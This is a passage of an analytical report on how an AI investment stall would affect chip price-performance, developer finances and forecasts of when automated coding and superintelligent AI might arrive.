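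Combined instructions save energy by spreading a fixed overhead across more arithmetic. In Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), whatever the instruction does. A single multiplication and addition takes 1.5, so when each instruction did only one, the overhead was twenty times the useful work. Nvidia's later chips multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, which has cut the overhead to 16 percent, so removing the rest would save less than a fifth of the energy.

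Chip designers could still make chips more specialised in other ways. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that the H100 uses around ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit calculation as the arithmetic alone requires. (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.) Some of the excess is control circuitry that every working chip needs, and some lets the chip do many different jobs. A chip that ran only transformers could omit some of the excess, but it would lose its value if developers moved to another kind of model. That is a real risk for buyers in a long stall, when researchers would have more reason to try other designs.

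Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. The names of chip generations, such as "3 nanometre", no longer correspond to any real dimension. On a 3-nanometre chip, neighbouring transistor gates sit about 48 nanometres apart, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projects that this distance will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrink by the same proportion in both directions, about 1.6 times as many will fit in the same area, a gain of about 3 percent a year. Manufacturers could add to this by stacking transistors in layers.

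Larger chips raise performance but don't necessarily make it cheaper. Dally's B200 joins two chips, each as big as current machines can print, and two pieces of silicon cost about twice as much as one. Joining them has other benefits, because data stays on fast connections within the package and manufacturers avoid making a single enormous chip, which would be more likely to contain a defect.

Memory is the main limit on how much cheaper AI computing can become. A chip can calculate only as fast as data reach it from memory. This rate is called memory bandwidth, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount a dollar buys grew by only 5 to 8 percent a year. At that pace, a hundredfold improvement would take 60 to 100 years. The cost of building AI chips already reflects this. Epoch AI estimated that memory rose from 52 percent of component spending at the start of 2024 to 63 percent by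 the end of 2025. Logic chips, which do the calculating, made up only 13 or 14 percent, so making them cheaper would reduce the total only slightly.

Sellers' margins could shrink too. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a gross margin of about 80 percent, or a price of roughly $32,000. If competition or weak demand cut the margin to 50 percent, the price would fall 2.5-fold to $12,800. Selling at cost would lower it fivefold. But margins can be cut to zero only once, and a buyer's total bill would fall by less because the servers, the network and the building also cost money. After that, the price would follow the cost of the components, which for the B200 are mostly memory at $2,900 and packaging at $1,100.

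Dally expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, better number formats and less data movement. He listed a further 10x to 100x from leaner, more specialised models, but that is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, so including it here would count it twice.

### How close are chips to the physical limits?

Heat is the basic constraint. Every calculation moves electric charge through the chip, and today's chips lose nearly all of that energy as heat. Physics sets a minimum for this. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

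k · T · ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This minimum, Landauer's limit, is a few billionths of a trillionth of a joule at room temperature. No practical transistor can work that close to it, because random thermal motion would keep flipping the bits. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed for reliable operation at ten to a hundred times the limit.

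They then added up the energy of a whole calculation:

energy per calculation = Q · N + C · L · N · V²

The first term is for the transistors, where Q is the energy for one switch and N is the number of switches. The second is for the wires that link them, where N is instead the number of wires that need charging, L is their average length, V is the voltage, and C is the capacitance per metre, or the charge each metre of wire needs per volt. Ho and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit calculation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, with at least one wire for each switch.

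The energy used by wires is harder to reduce. As transistors shrank, each one used less energy, but the capacitance of a metre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Shorter wires use less energy, and so does a lower voltage, because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Chips today run at about 0.7 volts. At 0.2 volts the wires would use about a twelfth as much energy, but some engineers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, which would only halve the wires' energy use. Below about 0.2 volts, transistors leak so much current that the total energy goes up again.

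Combining all the uncertain quantities, Ho and colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance that energy efficiency will stop improving after a gain of about 200-fold over the H100. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold. They also assumed that most wires are as short as those inside the units that do the arithmetic. That is optimistic for AI because, by their own figures, reading a 16-bit number from memory takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

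At the rate they cite for GPUs, a doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach a 200-fold gain about 21 years after the H100's release in 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best chips doubled their 16-bit performance per watt every 1.6 years. At that rate chips would get there in about 12 years, although the faster rate includes the one-time move to 16-bit hardware. So chips may reach the limit between the mid-2030s and the mid-2040s, soon enough to matter in a long stall.

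Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chips were free, the total cost would fall only elevenfold. To make the total a hundred times cheaper, at about $330, developers would need chips at least nine times more energy-efficient, even if the chips were free. If they spent half of the $330 on hardware, the chips would have to be 18 times more efficient. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, that would take about 11 years. Cheaper electricity would help, but electricity prices have not fallen nearly as fast as chip prices.

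Ho and colleagues consider only conventional chips, and other kinds of hardware could get past these limits. Reversible chips would recover the energy of each switch instead of losing it as heat, so Landauer's limit would no longer apply. Engineers would have to redesign the circuits to keep signals synchronized, which they have found very hard in digital chips. In-memory computing would do the arithmetic where the data are stored, which would remove much of the traffic between memory and chip. Optical links would carry data as light, without charging long wires. Analog chips would represent numbers by continuous physical quantities instead of bits. Each of these would have to compete with conventional chips, which have had decades of investment, and buyers would need software that can use the new hardware. A shortage of money in the field would make such projects harder to start, though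 a company with nothing to gain from another generation of conventional chips might have more reason to try.

### Who pays for better chips?

Expected sales largely fund the research and new factories that chip designers, manufacturers and memory makers need to make computing cheaper. If each improvement is harder than the one before, as in the law of idea production described earlier, steady progress needs steadily growing research. A stall in AI spending could then limit computing both directly and by slowing the growth in how much computing each dollar buys.

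It is hard to tell how strong this effect is. Spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If progress followed sales closely, a rise that large should have sped it up a great deal. Progress went from somewhere between 30 and 40 percent a year over the longer run to perhaps 49 percent, and the difference could be noise. But chips and factories take years to develop, so most of what the boom has paid for may not be on sale yet. The same lag would soften a crash, because designs already under way would still reach the market. Sales of phones and ordinary computers would also keep paying for part of the research into smaller transistors, but would do much less for the specialised memory and packaging that AI chips need.

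A crash could even make computing cheaper for a while. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, which at ten cents a kilowatt-hour costs seven cents an hour. Even with cooling, space and staff, running it costs far less than the $1.70 an hour at which customers could rent one for a year in October 2025. Once the owner has paid for the chip, renting it out at any price above the running cost is better than leaving it idle. If a crash left too many chips on the market, rents could fall severalfold and stay low for the five years or so that the chips remain useful.

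In 2026, however, the price of renting GPUs rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that by March a one-year H100 contract had risen to $2.35 an hour, almost 40 percent above October's low. Most people in the market had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, some customers renewed contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before, and providers had sold out of every kind of GPU they offer on demand. SemiAnalysis sells this data and helps buyers find capacity, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a shortage, but other figures also show rising prices. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), reports that the price of renting a B200 at short notice rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April.

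Memory was a large part of the cause. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis put contract prices for two common types of memory at about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or dropped new installations, which tightened supply further. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) notes that higher component prices account for about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft planned to invest in its 2026 financial year.

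By late summer, hardware prices looked unlikely to fall soon. According to Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for rented computing power, The Information reported that Nvidia systems shipping from early 2027 would cost around 17 percent more, and the market researcher TrendForce expected server memory prices to keep rising through the second half of 2027. Akash also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, costs about $7.8 million, against $4 million for the current one. The new rack therefore has to do about twice as much work to match the current one's price-performance, which it may well do. Newer chips remained better value even during the shortage. Akash reports that the median hourly rent in August 2026 was $7.98 for a B300 and $4.47 for an H200, which is an H100 with more memory. The B300 has about 3.5 times the H200's peak performance in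 bit-operations for 1.8 times the rent.

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so the 49 percent trend includes none of this. The shortage comes mostly from booming demand, and a collapse in AI spending would probably end it. A stall would be more worrying for the third premise if it happened because factories couldn't expand or a war cut off shipments. Developers would then bid for a fixed number of chips, and sellers could keep most of the benefit of any technical progress.

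### How long would a hundredfold fall take?

The table assumes flat spending and a constant rate of improvement in price-performance. It shows how long computing takes to become a hundred times cheaper, and how much more computing the same budget buys after ten years. The last column also counts better algorithms. It shows how long developers would need for a twelvefold gain in effective compute, which took one year at the illustrative rates before the stall. With flat spending, the compute for experiments grows as fast as chips improve, and in the middle case of the earlier model, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at that same rate.

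| Yearly gain in price-performance | Years to a hundredfold fall in cost | Computing per dollar after ten years | Years to a twelvefold gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 12 | 54x | 3 |
| 20% | 25 | 6x | 7 |
| 10% | 48 | 2.6x | 13 |

The uncertainty in the measured trend is much smaller than the uncertainty about whether it will continue. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the hundredfold fall is 9 to 15 years from now, while the estimates in the table's rows differ by decades.

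The sources of past gains give a rough way to choose between them. If Dally's tenfold is treated as a gain in cost, multiplying it by 1.6 for smaller transistors and by 2.5 to 5 for thinner margins gives a gain of 40x to 80x. That is not quite a hundredfold, and over a twenty-year stall it averages 20 to 25 percent a year. Dally works for the company that sells the chips, and his tenfold refers to efficiency, which may not all turn into lower prices. But the estimate leaves out anything engineers have not yet thought of, and observers have repeatedly been wrong about the end of progress in chips. For a long stall, about 20 percent a year seems a more reasonable guess than 49, with 10 percent plausible if chip research shrinks along with AI spending.

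If spending collapsed, lower profit margins and idle chips could make computing several times cheaper within a few years, a faster drop than the 49 percent trend. After that, prices would fall more slowly, because further progress would depend on improvements in transistors, memory and energy use.

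## Would the money and the motives survive a stall?

Cheaper chips only help developers that still have a budget and a reason to spend it. The argument's fourth premise is that they will have both, because the motives of profit, military advantage and scientific ambition outlast a stall. The evidence on profit improved considerably in late 2026, when a leading developer published its accounts.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

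Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet own much of the computing capacity that AI runs on. According to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), they spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a slightly higher total and puts the companies' plans for the whole year at $720 to $740 billion. The nine-month totals come from quarterly company figures, which auditors review but don't audit, and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

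The revenue that is supposed to justify this spending is much smaller. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) summarises Anthropic's figures from the prospectus it filed in October before going public. OpenAI is still private, and its figures reached the press through people who knew what it had told investors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) collects those reports, along with Anthropic's third-quarter results.

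| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Company figure, unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $0.6 billion | Company figure, unaudited |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Press reports, unaudited |

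The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value along with the company.

OpenAI's revenue has since stopped growing, at least for now. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The Journal's sources largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Annualized revenue is an informal measure, and OpenAI calculates it by adding a yearly projection of recent usage to its active subscriptions.

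### Why spending growth has to slow

Spending can't keep doubling every year, even if nothing goes wrong. In the first nine months of 2026, the four big companies' operations brought in $498 billion of cash, barely more than the companies invested. That cash was up 24 percent from a year earlier, while their investment was up 93 percent. If spending keeps growing faster than cash, the companies will have to draw on savings, lenders or new shareholders. Lenders have been willing so far, buying $218 billion of bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the same nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027. Even that would be growth of about 60 percent, well below this year's rate.

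The other limit is time. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once because they don't know what AI will earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Investors would rather pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one. Each round therefore takes at least as long as getting the hardware running, which takes longer for larger orders.

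| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | None |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

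From the first row to the last, investment grows about 10,000-fold and the wait grows by four or five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing power in mid-2025 and was expanding it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer waits would delay this to about 2035, for average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

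The totals for 2026 don't show this slowdown yet. One small sign of it is that Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Epoch AI gives several reasons why the effect might be weaker than it estimates. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, a government could pay for a crash programme, and investors might learn to predict returns without waiting for a product. Epoch AI still expects the waits to lengthen enough to slow growth.

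### What flat spending would mean

If spending stays flat and price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, the same budget buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At 1.5x a year, a fivefold increase takes four years instead of one. Growth of 20 percent a year seems a better guess for a long stall, and at that rate it takes almost nine years.

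The chips already installed make the start of the stall gentler. Suppose spending had been doubling each year, so that the computing power bought was tripling, and chips last five years. Most of the stock is then new, so little of it wears out in the first years of the stall. Total computing power still doubles in the first year of flat spending. Annual growth then slows to about 1.6x by the third year and settles at 1.5x in the fifth.

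Developers can also make training runs grow faster than the stock of compute by giving them a larger share of it. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two. But the share can't rise indefinitely, and raising it leaves less compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

They could also rent more of everyone else's chips. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s and estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of it at the end of 2025. If OpenAI doubled its share during a stall, it would gain as much computing power as it would from 1.7 years of falling chip prices.

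### Who would keep paying?

Customers already pay for a lot of AI research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion, and it spent $2.4 billion running its Claude models for them (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). After marketing and partners' fees, it kept 66 cents of each dollar, up from 2 cents a year earlier. It spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. On these figures, Anthropic could continue its research at roughly its present scale even if investors lost interest, as long as its customers stayed.

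The money and the motives might not survive a stall. OpenAI's sales stalled within two months partly because users were disappointed in one model, and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google's newest model is gaining market share. Because customers switch this easily, each developer has a strong reason to keep improving its models. But if nobody could improve them, the leaders would lose what sets them apart, and competition on price would reduce the margin that pays for research. Anthropic's 66 cents also reflects a shortage of computing power. The company told investors that demand exceeds its supply, so it has had little need to cut prices.

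The data centres would also still exist. The AI policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects frontier AI to get through a market crash partly because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of construction. He thinks all the computing power needed to build AGI may already be on its way. Such commitments can extend far ahead. Reuters reported that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company uses the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Totals of around $800 billion also include spending that may not happen.

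A contract secures future spending only if the company that signed it can pay, though. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly four times its current annualized revenue each year. If OpenAI couldn't pay, its suppliers and their lenders would bear the loss. According to Epoch AI, banks and insurers lend against a developer's promise of long-term payments, with the chips and buildings as collateral, and suppliers often back part of the risk. After a default, the lenders would own many chips and would want to rent them out, probably at a low price. The existing computing power would still be available, but the next round of building may not happen.

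Governments have their own reasons to continue AI development. Leicht describes them as important customers for AI that have also waived licensing and energy rules for it because it promises economic dominance and a national security advantage. Epoch AI gives an "AI Manhattan Project" as an example of how political will could shorten the waits for new hardware. Neither source shows that a government would replace private money on the scale of 2026, when four companies alone plan to invest more than $700 billion. Leicht expects political support to weaken after a crash, because politicians who had backed AI as a national priority would look as if they had fallen for hype.

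China may be the exception. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who thinks China is less exposed to a crash because its policy aims to use AI in factories, logistics and public services. That makes Chinese spending on AI steadier. But Lee contrasts this aim with building frontier models for their own sake, so steadier spending doesn't necessarily mean more work on dangerous AI.

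The number of competitors is a better reason to expect the effort to continue. It would stop only if every developer ran out of money or chose to quit, and none wants to go first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. One company's trouble also need not spread to the others. On 4 December 2026, while investors were reacting to OpenAI's stalled sales, Anthropic's shares were still trading 45 percent above the price it sold them for in November.

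But competitors' finances are more closely linked than their products. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models, and OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia. On the day of the OpenAI report, shares in Nvidia fell 8 percent and those in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12 percent, although a difficult Senate hearing may also have contributed to Nvidia's fall. A shock big enough to ruin one leading developer could cut off funding for the others at the same time.

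### What a crash would break

A commenter on Benjamin Todd's essay about a possible crash in AI stocks argues that a burst bubble would slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Compute and algorithms have improved exponentially because investment and the number of people in the field have grown exponentially, and a crash would probably end that growth. The commenter says a shortage of money would have done the iPhone much less harm, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 without a good way to invest it.

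Todd agrees that AI progress would slow a lot while investment in computing stayed well below its earlier level. But he distinguishes a fall in share prices from a fall in investment. Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value at one point in 2022, shortly before the present boom. The big cloud companies have steady income from other businesses, and Todd thought they might keep building through a crash. He now finds this less plausible than when he wrote the essay, because debt pays for more of the building and spending takes up much more of the companies' revenue. Cash figures for 2026 support his doubt. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together fell $45.2 billion short of covering their investment in the third quarter. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over.

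Todd also points out that past investment has "baked in" much of the growth in computing power, so a cut today might have little effect for a couple of years, by which time new advances could have revived investment. This persuaded the commenter that less investment and weaker AI were unlikely to keep reinforcing each other for long. The simple model of the stock supports Todd on the delay. If spending suddenly halved and stayed there, the stock would still grow about 1.5-fold a year for the first three years. If nobody bought another chip, it would shrink by only a tenth in three years and a third in four. The model leaves out wear from constant use, which could make chips fail in less than five years. The Bulletin also notes that AI chips lose their economic value within a few years, whereas the cheap optical fibre left over from the dot-com boom lasted for decades.

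People can leave the field faster than chips wear out. In a stall, startups without revenue would struggle to raise money, and fewer students and engineers would choose the field. Leicht doubts this would stop the main developers, because he thinks many of their researchers work there out of conviction and would accept lower pay. That's plausible for a core group, but they would still need funding for large experiments.

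The damage would reach well beyond AI. The Bulletin cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash on the scale of 2000 could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and $15 trillion held abroad. She also thinks the United States is poorly placed to respond because of a weaker dollar, high government debt and political pressure on its central bank. Leicht expects populist politicians to use a crash to attack AI companies, and groups that lost earlier fights over permits and copyright to reopen those fights. He also expects safety policy to lose credibility, which would affect whether the delay made anyone safer.

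### How large a fall would shrink research?

A smaller budget doesn't shrink research as long as cheaper chips make up the difference. Suppose a developer's research budget falls by a fraction *f* and stays there, while wages hold steady. Its staff shrinks to (1 − *f*) of what it was, and after a year the computing power it can afford is (1 − *f*) × 1.49 times the old level. Giving staff a weight of one third and compute two thirds, as in the earlier calculation of whether researchers could make up for missing compute, the combined input to research after one year is

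(1 − *f*) × 1.49^(2/3) ≈ (1 − *f*) × 1.30

times its old level. This is below 1 when *f* is more than about 23 percent. Smaller cuts only slow the growth of research. If chips improved by 20 percent a year, a cut of 11 percent would be enough. The table shows how long research would take to regain its old level of input after larger cuts.

| Lasting cut in research budget | Recovery if chips improve 49% a year | Recovery if chips improve 20% a year |
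|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 6 years |
| 75% | 5 years | 11 years |
| 90% | 9 years | 19 years |

Because ideas get harder to find, returning to the old level of input would not restore the old pace of progress. A glut of idle chips would shorten the wait for a recovery by making chips cheaper to rent, and falling wages would shorten it too.

Spending has risen so fast that returning to the level of a year ago would take a much deeper cut than 23 percent. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four big companies would have to cut their investment by 46 percent to get back to what they spent in the third quarter of 2025. Such a cut would affect researchers more slowly than one in the developers' own budgets, because the chips already installed would keep running.

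Losing outside money would affect the two leading developers very differently. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, so it could have broken even by cutting its research computing by at most 12 percent. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. To cover its costs from revenue, it would have had to cut them by 52 percent, which, if spread equally, would leave its research input 38 percent lower a year later. It has time to adjust, because its balance sheet of more than $130 billion would cover almost three years of cash burn at this year's projected $45 billion. The money would run out sooner if its computing bills grow as planned.

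Anthropic depends more on its customers than on its investors. Without savings, a drop of a little under a fifth in its first-half revenue would have forced it to cut research, assuming that serving and marketing costs fell in proportion to sales. It had $131.7 billion in savings in June and raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November, but it has promised much of its future spending to suppliers even if revenue falls short.

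Together, the two companies covered about 70 percent of their third-quarter costs from revenue. If every investor had left, neither company had used its savings, and customers and staff had moved from the weaker company to the stronger, their combined spending would have fallen by about 30 percent. If that cut were spread evenly over all their costs, research would shrink, but after a year of falling chip prices it would be less than a tenth smaller than before. Research would shrink much more than that only if a large share of customers left too.

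## How many years of delay do the models predict?

To estimate how long a stall would delay dangerous AI, forecasters need a model that links research inputs to AI capabilities. They have modeled what would happen if compute grew more slowly, stopped growing, or fell by 90%.

### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose version of the idea-production law appeared earlier, also used it to forecast time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute and rises as a power of it, with an exponent γ (gamma):

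growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of A)

As before, the growth rate of *A*, algorithmic efficiency, settles at λ/β times that of experiment compute. If developers always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, this becomes

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

The terms that multiply the growth of total compute are constants, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold and the horizon grows 3.3-fold, doubling every seven months. That matches the record from 2019 to 2025, but they derived the 3.5-fold figure from the same record, so the match is not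 an independent check.

To test the power law on models that differed in compute but not in method, they used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each trained in several sizes. This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in time horizon (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest one with too little data for its size. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have achieved the same training error, R² rose to 0.949.

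This weakly supports the link between compute and horizon, and the researchers themselves describe the evidence as limited. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's horizon on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. The evidence also doesn't test the other half of the model, in which less compute slows the improvement of algorithms.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that hardware will keep getting cheaper at its past rate. Compute then grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time at those tasks arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

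A slowdown delays the stricter standard more because models reach it later, so more of the progress toward it happens at the slower pace. If growth halves on a certain date, a milestone that was one year away arrives one year late, and one that was five years away arrives five years late.

Adding staff numbers to the model changes the forecast little. If compute growth halves but staff numbers keep rising 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by 45 percent instead of 50. Allowing γ to fall as compute rises matters far more. This version fitted the researchers' data slightly better, and it delayed a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The researchers therefore regard their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing.

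They did not forecast a complete freeze in compute, but their equations imply that one would slow progress severely. In the middle case of the earlier table, algorithmic efficiency rises 12-fold over ten years of flat compute. With γ at 0.45, the time horizon only about triples, which is roughly how much it used to grow in a single year. A tenfold increase in the horizon would take more than a century at β = 1, and about 21 years at β = 0.5.

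### Why the date of a freeze matters

The other two calculations use a model in which AI does speed up research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI developer. It then forecasts how long AI would take to match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, an ability the project calls research taste, and how long it would take to get from there to ASI. Effective compute drives progress throughout, and the AI systems contribute to the research as they improve.

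One of the model's developers ran it with growth in training and experiment compute stopping on different dates, while the number of human researchers kept growing. The runs used the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the model.

| Compute growth | Automated coder | Time from automated coder to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
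| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

The early freeze delays the automated coder by nine years and the late one by about a year. The late freeze causes less delay because a freeze takes away only future growth, so the shortage of chips takes time to build. If experiment compute would otherwise have tripled each year, after one year the developer has a third of the compute it would have had, and after three years it has a twenty-seventh. A developer that is a year from its goal when the freeze begins gets there before the shortage becomes serious. It also starts with four to nine times as many chips as it would have had in a freeze two years earlier, assuming chips grow two- to threefold a year.

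The effect on research builds up slowly for the same reason. After polling AI researchers and interviewing some of them, the model's developers estimated that ten times the experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort. They think 100 times the coding labour yields only about two to three times the effort. From these figures, the developer who ran the freeze estimated that about 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from compute. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 30 percent of its normal rate, but it would average about half the normal rate over the first twelve years.

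If half of all progress comes from bigger training runs and half from better algorithms, a freeze removes the first half and slows the second to half speed. Progress then runs at a quarter of its former rate, so the roughly three years that remained become about twelve. This roughly explains the result for 2027.

The arrival of ASI probably matters more for catastrophic risk than the arrival of the automated coder. Even the late freeze lengthens the stage after the automated coder from 1.3 to 4 years, so ASI arrives around 2035 instead of 2031. A late freeze could therefore do little to delay the automation of coding and still add several years before ASI, at a time when AI is already doing much of the research. The early freeze delays ASI by at least 12 years.

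These dates depend on uncertain assumptions. The project acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. It also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the one before, because AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo reports that using a plain exponential trend instead, with his other settings unchanged, delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034, a shift more than half as large as that from the 2027 freeze.

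### A tenfold cut in compute

Another 2026 analysis used a modified version of the same model to estimate how much progress would slow if a developer lost 90 percent of its research compute and stayed at that level. The cut applied equally to experiments, AI researchers and training runs. In the median case, progress was about 6x slower than for a developer whose compute was frozen but not cut, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5x to 8x. This slowdown is in addition to the effect of the freeze itself.

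The analysis needed to treat training differently because a cut reduces the compute a developer uses each year, not the compute that has already gone into its best model. Several models of AI progress multiply all of that past compute by the current level of algorithmic efficiency. This works well enough while both grow smoothly, but it gives wrong results when compute suddenly falls.

Suppose a developer has put 100 units of compute into its best model and had been spending another 100 a year, but now can spend only 10. Shrinking the stock to 10 would imply that its best model had become much less capable, although the developer still has it. If algorithms became three times better over the next year, only the 10 new units would benefit, and the total would rise to about 118. Multiplying the whole stock of 110 units by the efficiency gain would give 330, as if the developer had retrained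 its old model with the new methods without using any more compute.

The analysis therefore lets better algorithms improve only new spending:

dM/dt = A × T

where *M* is the effective compute embodied in the best model and *T* is training compute per year. The rate of progress is A × T / M. When *T* falls tenfold, so does the rate of progress. It then recovers, because better algorithms make each new unit of compute worth more while *M* grows more slowly than before. If the cut didn't affect research, the developer would end up behind by only as long as algorithms take to improve tenfold, which is about two years at threefold a year.

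The lasting slowdown comes from research. With a tenth of the compute for experiments, research effort falls by a factor of about 2.5, according to the polled estimate. The developer also has to make up for its smaller training runs with better algorithms, and these get harder to find. Let *N* be the overall slowdown. To reach a given capability with a tenth of the training compute, progressing *N* times more slowly, the developer needs algorithms 10/*N* times better than it would have needed without the cut. So

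N = 2.5 × (10/N)^β

This gives a slowdown of 5x at β = 1, 4x at β = 0.5 and about 6.3x at β = 2, so the slowdowns for all three β values in the earlier table fall within the published interval. If ideas didn't get harder to find at all, *N* would be 2.5, and if they got harder extremely fast, it would approach 10. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving today.

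The model treats all training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes have to restart from scratch, for example to use a new design, and that would take much longer with a tenth of the compute, so a real cut would probably cause a somewhat larger slowdown than 6x. A cut made two years before the automated coder arrives would cause a slowdown of about 5x, slightly less than 6x, because human researchers would still be doing more of the work.

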